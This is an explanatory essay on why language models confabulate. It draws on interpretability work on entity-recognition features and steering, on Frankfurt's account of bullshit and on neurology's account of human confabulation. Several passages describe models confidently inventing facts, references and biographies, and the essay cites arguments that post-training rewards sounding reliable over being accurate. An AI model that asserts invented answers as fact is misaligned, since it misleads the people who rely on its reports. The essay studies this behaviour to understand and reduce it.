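# Do language models know when they do not know? Knowledge-awareness mechanisms and whether confabulation shows indifference to truth

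## What happens inside a language model when it makes something up?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which city the botanist Tove Lindqvard grew up in. No such botanist exists. The chatbot might reply that it has no information about her, or it might reply "Uppsala" in the same tone it would use to name the capital of France. The second reply is a confabulation. Researchers disagree about whether a model that gives such a reply has a working check on its own knowledge that went wrong in this case, or has no such check at all.

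### Predicting the next word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, describes a setting called temperature that controls this choice. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values give more varied text. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different tries. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a new seed gives new draws.

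During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model only gets examples of fluent language to imitate. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. But a model has very little from which to infer where someone grew up. After the words "Tove Lindqvard grew up in", ordinary prose nearly always continues with a place and rarely with an admission of ignorance, so places get most of the probability, and the Scandinavian-looking name presumably shifts it towards Scandinavian places.

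*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is correct. For arbitrary facts, with no pattern to learn, the expected rate of false answers is at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to model language.

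Test results are consistent with this account. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about nonexistent concepts, it is well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. In the benchmark's own results, models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, so an invented botanist is a fair stand-in for an obscure real one.

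Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then turn it into a chat model by post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on rewards for good replies. This teaches the model to answer as an assistant. Some of the examples show the assistant declining to answer because it lacks the information. Declining for this reason is called abstention, which is different from refusing a harmful request.

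Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku could either guess or decline to answer, depending on how it was prompted. They first ran it as a base model, without the formatting that marks a conversation, and gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It continued with pickleball. When they put the same question to it in a chat, its reply was an apology that it had no definite record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers regard the guess as the model's natural behaviour and the apology as behaviour added by later training.

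How much post-training adds to a model's tendency to abstain varies a great deal. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered almost the same share correctly, 24% and 22%, so the difference was in how often they guessed when they could not answer. Developers release models that rarely abstain partly because of how tests award points.

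### How a model recalls a fact

Today's chatbots mostly use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers that the text passes through in order. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, the list has 2,048 entries and the stack has 28 layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a given position. It adds to it:

x′ = x + a + m

Here x is the vector before the layer and x′ is the vector after it. This vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. The term a comes from the layer's attention heads, the only parts that move information between positions in the text. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

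An attention head computes a "query" from the vector at one position and a "key" from the vector at each position it can draw on. It converts the match between the query and each key into a weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses them to mix information from those positions into the vector at the query's position. *Deep Learning for Physicists* illustrates this with a text about the 1962 Nobel Prize for work on DNA. If Rosalind Franklin's name appears beside Francis Crick's, a head can add some of the information associated with "Franklin", including the theme of sexism in science, to the vector at "Crick".

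Together, these parts can retrieve a fact. The standard account of how this happens comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and traced how the models produced the answer ("Apple"). They found that recall took three steps.

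1. **Early layers enrich the subject.** At the last token of the name, the layers add attributes of the person or thing to the residual stream. When the researchers translated GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" back into words, they got "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark", among others. The early MLPs do most of this work. Switching them off cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
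2. **Attention carries information to the last position**, where the answer has to appear. What the question asks for ("is owned by") arrives first and information about the subject follows, in the middle and upper layers. When the researchers blocked the route from the subject at those layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.
3. **Upper layers extract the attribute.** Of everything the subject's vector holds, one item has to win. In the cases where the researchers saw attention pick out the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the words the subject's vector favoured. The attention update put it first.

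The last two steps overlap in the original account, where the attention heads select the attribute as they fetch it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later summarized them as separate steps, in which the middle layers carry the information and the upper layers extract the attribute.

This three-step account is only approximate. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, and they saw attention extract the answer in roughly 70% of them. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, for the smallest set of layers that must process "Angela Merkel" for the model to answer "German". They tested whether a layer was dispensable by feeding it the activations for a different person, such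 as Bill Gates, and checking whether the answer stayed the same. For most facts the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most a second set of layers could do the same job. Because no single layer holds the fact, there is no single place to check whether the model lacks it.

When the question is about Tove Lindqvard, the first step has little to load, but the later steps run anyway, and some of them do not need a subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified "relation heads", attention heads that respond to the kind of answer requested and hardly at all to the person in question. If the answer should be a city, such a head promotes cities, whoever the person is. This helps explain why a baseless answer is nearly always of the right kind, though preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Cheang and colleagues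 studied such wrong answers directly, as when a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". In LLaMA-3-8B, corrupting the vectors at the name disturbed these answers much less than it disturbed correct ones.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

A model's activations are the vectors and other numbers it computes while it runs. Researchers use a handful of methods to look for signs of knowledge or ignorance in these activations.

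A **probe** is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be wrong. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no such label. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of directions from a very large dictionary,

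x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

under a penalty that keeps nearly all the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on at zero. The few directions in use at any moment are called features, and many of them turn out to have a meaning a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of name.

**Steering** tests what a direction does by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs (x′ = x + αd) and checking whether the output changes.

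**AUROC** measures how well a signal separates two classes. For a signal meant to flag errors, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen right one. A signal no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.0.

Being able to read a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. The activations could clearly indicate that a name is unfamiliar, and the model could still answer "Uppsala" because the components that produce the answer don't use that information. Kazei (2026) makes this point in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* and adds that a probe may be detecting features of the question rather than anything the model has computed about it. If most of the questions a model gets wrong mention the year 2025, a probe can score well by detecting "2025". Kazei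 proposes training a second classifier on only the wording and other features of the question, and crediting the probe only with what it adds beyond that classifier.

Steering gives better evidence that a model uses a direction, because it changes the model's activations directly. Its weakness is that the changes can be far stronger than the model's normal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, added vectors about twice as large as the residual stream vector itself. Lindsey and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also had to push features well above their normal levels, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. A large push that changes an answer proves that the direction can matter, but it is harder to establish how much it matters at ordinary strength.

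### What counts as a confabulation

A language model confabulates when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question but gives a fluent, confident answer that is false or baseless. The more common word is "hallucination", but some researchers dislike it. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, while a language model has no sensory experience. They thought "confabulation" was much closer to what a model does, because psychiatrists use it for patients, often with dementia or brain injury, who fill gaps in memory with invented details and do not recognise them as invented. Another complaint is that "hallucination" now covers almost every way in which a model can be wrong.

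*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

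The narrow sense has the advantage that researchers can test for it without looking inside the model. Farquhar's group asks a model the same question several times, sorts the answers by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. This measure predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Kalai and colleagues saw similar variation when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

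But a model can be ignorant without answering arbitrarily. A model with no knowledge of Lindqvard might favour Uppsala so strongly that it gives that answer every time, and the scatter test would miss it. Kazei sets his models to always pick the most likely token, so the seed has no effect, but he still counts their confident wrong answers as confabulations. The wider definition covers both cases.

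He also describes confabulation as a reconstruction "the model does not recognize as wrong". This follows the psychiatric usage, but it assumes that nothing in the model registers the lack of knowledge, which needs to be tested. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes human memory as having a kind of editor, which checks what comes to mind against other memories and the task at hand. People confabulate when this editor fails and lets errors through. Language models, according to the paper, have no built-in fact-checking, and the more advanced systems have at most some rudimentary self-monitoring. If this is right, the term "confabulation" fits how models behave better than it fits the cause of that behaviour.

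One explanation is that a model that confabulates is indifferent to truth, meaning that whether a statement is true has no bearing on whether the model makes it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered this indifference the mark of bullshit. The other explanation is that a process inside the model normally holds back unsupported answers, and the model confabulates when that process misfires or something overrides it.

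## What is the difference between a failed truth check and indifference to truth?

Both explanations come from the study of people. Philosophers developed the idea of indifference to truth to say what is wrong with a certain kind of talk. The idea of a failed check comes from neurology, where doctors have long described patients who sincerely report things that never happened. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, as people do, so both ideas need some adjusting before anyone can test them on a model.

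### Frankfurt on bullshit

Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, develops his definition of bullshit from a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite that way, but he accepts the story for the sake of argument. He reads Wittgenstein's complaint as being that Pascal described her feelings without giving any thought to whether the description was accurate. She was not lying, because she did feel terrible. Nor had she made a careless mistake, since that would require her attention to have slipped while she was trying to get the description right, and she was not trying. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the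 essence of bullshit.

A truth check fails when someone who normally checks what they say lets an error through because their attention slipped. In the story, Wittgenstein takes the harsh view that Pascal was indifferent to the truth, meaning that she was not checking at all.

To lie about how much money is in his pocket, a man needs a belief about how much is there and has to give a different figure, so the truth limits what he can say. The bullshitter has no such limit. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers because he wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot. Such a speaker cares about accuracy only so far as it affects what he can get away with. For most people, Frankfurt writes, the falsity of a statement is a reason not to make it, though perhaps a weak and easily overridden one, but for the bullshitter it is no reason for or against.

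On Frankfurt's account, a speaker who gives even a little weight to whether his claims are false is not indifferent to truth, however often he says false things. Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and still be defective because of how it was made. Whether a chatbot's answer is bullshit in his sense therefore depends on how the chatbot produced it, so we can't tell from the answer's wording or by checking it against an encyclopedia.

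### The argument that chatbots bullshit

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several writers called it a bullshitter. Wyatt said in *Output first*, a July 2026 conference talk, that the academic debate took off with *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow.

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next, so in their view its function is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. Conveying facts is not part of that function, although true sentences are often likely ones. They conclude that "lie" and "hallucinate" are the wrong words for a chatbot's false statements. A chatbot does not lie, because a liar says something he believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. It does not hallucinate, because it perceives nothing and produces false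 sentences by the same process as true ones, so a false sentence is not a sign that anything unusual has happened.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater then turn to Frankfurt, whose text allows two readings. Mostly he describes bullshit as lacking a concern with truth. But he also writes that the bullshitter always tries to deceive people about what he is up to, by posing as someone who is informing them. Pascal hardly fits that description, since she was surely not trying to mislead Wittgenstein about how well she knew the feelings of dogs. They therefore define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divide it into hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit, which involves no such intention.

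They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and it is designed to produce text that convinces people, whether or not the text is accurate, so it is still indifferent to truth. On this argument, ChatGPT's correct answers are bullshit as well. It may be right far more often than chance, but so may a human bullshitter, since a good deal of truth makes bullshit more convincing.

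Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise a difficulty with calling ChatGPT a bullshitter because it doesn't intend to tell the truth. A rock doesn't intend to either, and nobody would call it a bullshitter. They answer that a rock produces no text, while ChatGPT produces sentences that look like assertions, and its makers designed it to make those sentences persuasive.

They are less sure about hard bullshit. They think some ChatGPT users intend to mislead, such as a student who hands in a generated essay and wants the marker to think an attentive person wrote it. They also suggest that ChatGPT itself might have something like this intention. Its training resembles the artificial selection that breeders practise, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing goals. If so, ChatGPT's goal is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. They admit that this argument depends on controversial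 views about the mind.

Both halves of the argument by cases have a weakness. If having no intentions is enough for indifference, then no discovery about how a model works could count against the charge. A model that abstained whenever it lacked the answer, and never said anything false, would still be a soft bullshitter. That may be an acceptable use of the word, but it makes the claim untestable. The other half infers what goes on inside a model from what its developers trained it to do. That inference is unsafe, because natural selection rewards survival and reproduction and still produced animals that check things. Researchers have to examine language models to find out whether training for convincing text has produced any checking in them.

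Two more recent versions of the charge locate the indifference more precisely. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, places it in the reward that developers use in post-training. Raters prefer confident, complete answers, so the reward favours sounding reliable and, he argues, does not favour truth for its own sake. Other researchers have proposed a Bullshit Index to measure how loosely a model's claims follow its internal confidence. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, places the indifference in the model itself. In his view, current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. DeVilling could be right about the reward even if a model still had some working check on truth, perhaps left over from pretraining. Mácha's claim leaves much less room for such a check, so evidence that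 a model's answers depend on an internal estimate of their truth would count heavily against his claim.

### Replies to the argument

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models often bullshit but thinks that Hicks, Humphries and Slater reached the conclusion too quickly. Even soft bullshit needs a speaker. If a language model has no mind, it may not be saying anything, just as stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" do not greet anyone. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to attitudes. A model does this when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. The test is whether information that would confirm or refute the answer has any influence on whether the model gives it.

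On this definition, a model bullshits whenever it generates the next word without any constraint. Fisher takes this to be the default, though a model can avoid it. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It placed the accident at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and added press photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same question by saying that there was no widely known incident of this kind. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers. One pair of replies is weak evidence for that, since answers vary between attempts, and training on more examples of abstention could have had the same effect without any checking.

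The checks Fisher proposes mostly rely on something outside the model. A system could compare a draft answer with online sources before showing it to the user. It could pass a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates the answer, or it could retrieve a passage from a document and repeat it. None of these checks guarantees a correct answer, and Fisher does not require one. On her account, a person who repeats a falsehood from a bad newspaper has made a mistake but has not bullshitted. She treats models the same way, distinguishing an error that gets past a check from an answer that was never checked.

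Her definition leaves one case unclear. Suppose a model declines to say where Tove Lindqvard, the invented botanist, grew up, because nothing inside it responds to the name. The model has not checked an answer for truth, because it has not yet produced one, but its lack of knowledge has still prevented an assertion. If Frankfurt's idea is that truth should make some difference to what a speaker asserts, this kind of mechanism ought to meet that condition at least partly, even though it works on the question and not on the answer.

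*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025, *Ethics and Information Technology*) rejects the charge of bullshit altogether and argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's, did not fully answer the argument on its own terms. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge 2025, *Times Higher Education*) gives the main reasoning more briefly. Routledge points out that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. The bullshitter threatens respect for truth because he pursues an ulterior motive without regard to it. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether his lines are true, but nobody accuses him of bullshitting, because he has no ulterior motive. Routledge argues that chatbots have none either.

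This is a good objection to the word "bullshit", but a much weaker one to the claim that language models are indifferent to truth, because the actor in the example really is indifferent to the truth of his lines.

Routledge also argues that it is misleading to call a language model indifferent to truth, because a model that predicts likely words can track truth indirectly. He compares it to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but in doing so helps people find geographic north. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", for example, the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and on later training.

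The comparison is apt, and it also shows a limit of indirect tracking. A compass needle beside a strong magnet still points somewhere, and the hiker cannot tell from the dial that the reading is worthless. A model that tracked truth only indirectly would be accurate about Shakespeare, where many texts agree, but would name a home town for Lindqvard just as readily. Indirect tracking makes true answers more common, but unlike a check, it does not hold back an answer when there is nothing to track.

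David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) question the claim that everything chatbots produce is bullshit. As Wyatt describes their argument, they agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but think people should look for it in the text rather than in the process that produced it. They point out that developers train some models further for correctness and that those models do appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. They also object to comparing a program with a human bullshitter, who could care about the truth but doesn't, because it is doubtful that a program could care about anything. They want an account that counts only some answers as bullshit, and on theirs, an answer is bullshit because of faults in the answer itself, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or shallowness.

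Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In the first, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and it lists five that do not exist. In the second, a user asks Claude to review a draft paper as a tough referee would, and it finds real flaws that the author had missed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account implies that both answers are bullshit, but most people would say so only about the first. Wyatt grants that none of this is decisive, because a more refined account of the process might also distinguish the two cases. Fisher's account arguably does, if something assessed the content of Claude's review.

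Wyatt supplies the definition that Gunkel and Coghlan did not. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He simplified this from an account by the philosopher Florian Cova. In Cova's example, a diner orders a dish with a magnificent French name and receives sardines in oil. The waiter's description was accurate in its way, but it did not help the diner choose his dinner. Wyatt says that a system is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He concludes that models are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense", since they produce bullshit in some settings and not in others.

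For someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer, Wyatt's definition is probably the most useful of these. He does not intend it to help choose between the two explanations of confabulation, and it doesn't, since five invented articles are equally worthless to the reader whether a truth check failed or never existed. But one of his examples comes close to addressing that choice. He imagines a model that has learned only from medical articles, and its developers have trained it always to answer. If someone asks when Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman in Thomas Jefferson's household, was born, the model is disposed to produce bullshit. Wyatt contrasts it with a model that answers directly only when it has the relevant information, so the two differ in what they do when information is missing.

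Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots neither hallucinate, confabulate nor bullshit, and that none of these metaphors helps anyone understand factual mistakes. Their warning is fair where a metaphor implies a mind that may not exist. But the difference between a failed check and no check does not depend on there being a mind. A smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent in a fire, and so does an empty alarm case, but an engineer who opened both would find that only the first contains a detector that failed.

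### How people confabulate

A doctor asks a patient who retired twenty years ago what he did yesterday, and the patient says he was at the office doing the end-of-year stocktaking. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, opens a collection of research on confabulation with this example. German neurologists first applied the term in the early 1900s to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe form of memory loss, and others later extended it to people who deny that they are blind or paralysed.

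Hirstein, a philosopher, had offered a single, two-phase explanation for all of these conditions in his 2005 book, *Brain Fiction*. First, damage to memory or perception causes the brain to produce a false memory or a false impression of the world. Then the brain's executive processes, a separate set that normally monitors its work and corrects errors, fail to reject it. These processes depend heavily on the frontal lobes.

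Hirstein adds the second phase mainly because memory loss alone does not make people confabulate. Many patients with damage only to the hippocampus or other parts of the temporal lobes admit that they cannot remember. The patients prone to confabulating are those whose damage includes the underside of the frontal lobes, for instance after an aneurysm in a small artery there. Hirstein sees the same pattern in blindness. People who lose their sight normally notice and ask for help, but patients with Anton's syndrome insist that they can see. In these patients, damage to the visual areas typically comes with damage further forward in the brain.

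Under Hirstein's six conditions, a person confabulates when she makes a claim that she believes and feels sure of, the claim is ill-grounded, and she does not know that it is but should. "Should" here means that she would have known if her executive processes had been working properly. This condition separates confabulation from ordinary error by requiring a failure of these processes. The claim does not have to be false, so a Korsakoff's patient who is wrong about the day of the week four times and then correctly says "Tuesday" may still be confabulating. Hirstein and Frankfurt both classify a statement by how it came about.

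A failed truth check and indifference to truth describe very different people. *Brain Fiction* treats confabulating patients as sincere, and most researchers agree. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes a patient, Henry, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. Henry was trying to answer the questions and did not intend to deceive anyone. He was defending what he believed with whatever seemed plausible. A bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, by contrast, has some other purpose and hides it.

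An older theory, which would make the patients more like bullshitters, holds that they invent answers to fill gaps in memory and avoid embarrassment. The evidence is mostly against it. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) reports that patients who confabulate on some questions still say "I don't know" when asked what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. If they were covering for their memory, they would have an obvious reason to invent answers to these questions. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) accepts that gap-filling may explain some passing inventions in conversation, but reports no link between it and the more serious cases, in which patients act on their false beliefs. Another proposal is that wishful thinking shapes what patients say. Their stories are often flattering or pleasant, though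 some are dark.

Researchers also dispute the second phase. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* points out that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on tests of executive function than patients with equally severe memory loss who do not confabulate. A general weakness in checking therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The paper instead favours a narrower filter, also at the front of the brain, that sorts thoughts about the present from memories and plans. Others blame a disturbed sense of time, as *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) notes. Under the filter hypothesis, confabulation is still the failure of a check, but a more specialised check than Hirstein had in mind.

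The philosopher Neil Levy (2005), reviewing *Brain Fiction*, thought the theory had "a stage too many". Many confabulations are plausible to a listener who does not know the patient's history, so there is little reason to think that the process that produced them was faulty. Even the wild ones might come from a healthy process. Perhaps every brain constantly produces fantastic suggestions, and in most people a check rejects them before they reach awareness. Levy also asked whether the check is sometimes intact too. A patient with no memory of the past week may be explaining his situation as anyone would, from the clues in the room, and may go wrong only because he lacks information that other people have.

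Levy's one-stage version suits language models better than Hirstein's original because nothing has to break for a model to produce a false answer. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to false answers even when all the training text is true. Levy's version also removes one of the objections that Hicks, Humphries and Slater made. They are right that a model generates its true and false sentences by the same process, but a check can still fail, provided that it is a further process that acts on what the generator produces or determines whether the model answers. Hirstein's requirement that the speaker believe the claim must be dropped, or at least set aside until philosophers agree on whether models have beliefs. The remaining definition requires only an ill-grounded answer and a process that would normally have stopped it.

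### Four tests

None of these accounts includes a way to tell a failed check from indifference inside a language model. Combining Frankfurt's and Hirstein's definitions gives four tests, which neither of them proposed.

**Signal.** A truth check needs an internal state that varies with whether the model knows the answer. If tests found no such state, that would rule out the failed-check hypothesis for the questions tested. Finding one would not rule out indifference to truth, because a speaker can be indifferent while knowing that she doesn't know. Pascal, for example, must have known that she had no idea how a run-over dog feels when she said she felt like one.

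One question is whether the model's internal state tracks truth or only familiarity. The two usually go together, because models know more about famous people than about obscure ones. To separate them, researchers need cases such as a trivia question about a celebrity, where the name is familiar but the answer is not. A signal that tracks only familiarity is a crude stand-in for a truth check, and it will fail predictably in such cases.

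To test whether the model **uses** the state, researchers have to change it, for example by steering, and see if this affects whether the model asserts something. The effect has to be specific. If the intervention makes the model decline every question or produce gibberish, it reveals little about a check.

The **policy** question is whether a low signal usually stops the assertion in ordinary use, when nobody is interfering with the model. A mechanism can respond to a strong intervention in the laboratory but rarely prevent an answer in practice. Hirstein's "should know" presupposes a check that works most of the time.

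A third possibility is that a model has truth checks for some kinds of questions but not others. Hirstein suggests that people may have no general ability to monitor their own thoughts, only separate abilities that each cover some of them. A model might likewise have a check for questions about named people but none for, for example, references to journal articles. An invented reference would then not be a failed check, because the model has no check for references. It also would not mean that the model is indifferent to truth in general.

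| Test | Indifference to truth | Failed check | No check for this kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Either result is possible | The state varies with knowledge | The state is missing or idle for these claims, though it may work for others |
| Target | Any signal that affects answers follows familiarity or plausibility, not truth | The signal predicts whether the model has the right answer better than familiarity alone does | No signal of truth affects these claims, though one may affect others |
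| Use | Changing a signal of truth makes no difference to what the model asserts | Lowering the signal produces abstention, and raising it produces answers | Changes affect other kinds of claim and leave these alone |
| Policy | The model answers about as often on a low signal as on a high one | A low signal usually produces abstention; in a confabulation the signal was wrongly high or something overrode it | The model answers these questions whether it knows or not, but often abstains on others |

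A model may show neither a failed truth check nor indifference to truth. For example, it might pass the test of use but fail the test of policy because its signal of truth has only a weak effect on whether it answers, and it answers most of the time regardless. By Frankfurt's standard, this model is not indifferent to truth, because even a weak and easily overridden reason counts as a reason. But its confabulations are not failures of a check that normally works, either. A model may also have a check for one kind of claim and none for another, so researchers have to run the tests separately on each kind.

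## How does a model register that it does not recognise a name?

Researchers looking for an internal signal of knowledge have made the most progress with questions about named people and things, because it is easy to test what a model can recall about them. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active mainly on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active mainly on names it cannot. Steering with these features changed whether the chat model answered or abstained. Later studies confirm that such features separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but suggest that the particular ones Ferrando's group identified have only a small effect on whether the model answers or abstains in normal use.

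### Sorting names by what the model can recall

The researchers took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each name they collected facts, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director, and turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, for example "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name known if the model completed at least two of its sentences correctly, and unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They discarded the other names.

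A name is labelled "unknown" if it is real but this model cannot recall the listed facts about it. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are noisy. A name can be labelled known because the model guessed that a film is a drama, or inferred a city's country from the language of its name. The model can also recall a good deal about a song but not the listed facts, so the song is labelled unknown.

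The researchers then ran the model on the sentences and read the residual stream at the last token of each name, where the early layers gather what the model can recall about the subject. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models, to split each vector into thousands of features, and looked for the few that depended on whether the model knew the name.

### The separation score

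For each feature in each layer, the researchers computed a separation score:

score = (share of known names that activate the feature) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that is active on 160 of 200 known players and 10 of 100 unknown ones scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A feature that responds to every player's name scores 1 − 1 = 0, however strongly it responds. To look for features that mark unknown names, the researchers subtracted the known fraction from the unknown fraction, so a feature active on 5% of known players and 65% of unknown ones would score 0.60.

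A feature could score well on players because it relates to basketball, so the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types of name. A feature that scored 0.5 on all four would rank above one that scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities. They also dropped any feature that was active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text, since it was unlikely to be specific to names. The top feature in each direction became the known-entity feature and the unknown-entity feature ("entity" is the field's word for anything with a name).

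In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types of name were also in the middle layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The attention heads that fetch the answer from the name are in higher layers, so the model has already computed whether the name is familiar before they act.

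### What the features respond to

The known-entity feature is active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", a made-up film called "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Both film titles end in the same word, so a feature that is active on only one of them at that word must be responding to the whole title.

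Ferrando and colleagues judged the link between the features and word predictability too weak to explain what the features do. They tested for it because an unfamiliar name such as "Joordan" is also an unlikely string of letters. They ran three models on a large sample of web text and compared each feature's activity with the probability the model had given to the current token. The correlations were all below 0.07, although the unknown-entity features did tend to be active on less probable tokens.

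They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, in the same order. This is the expected pattern for unfamiliar titles, though some of them may have appeared in the training data. But the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half of the songs in the two Gemma models, so its inactivity is poor evidence that a model recognises a title.

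### Steering the model into abstaining or answering

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about unknown names, 100 for each type. The model declined to answer some of them without any intervention, and nearly all of them when the researchers added the direction of the unknown-entity feature to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. As a control, they added randomly chosen features at the same strength. The intervention also worked on famous names. When asked where LeBron James was born, the unmodified model correctly answered Akron, Ohio, but the steered model replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces.

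In another test, they removed the unknown-entity direction instead of adding it, by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no layer could write along that direction. The model then abstained far less often. This result is valuable because it does not depend on adding the direction at an unusually large strength, although editing the whole model could also disturb other computations that use the same direction.

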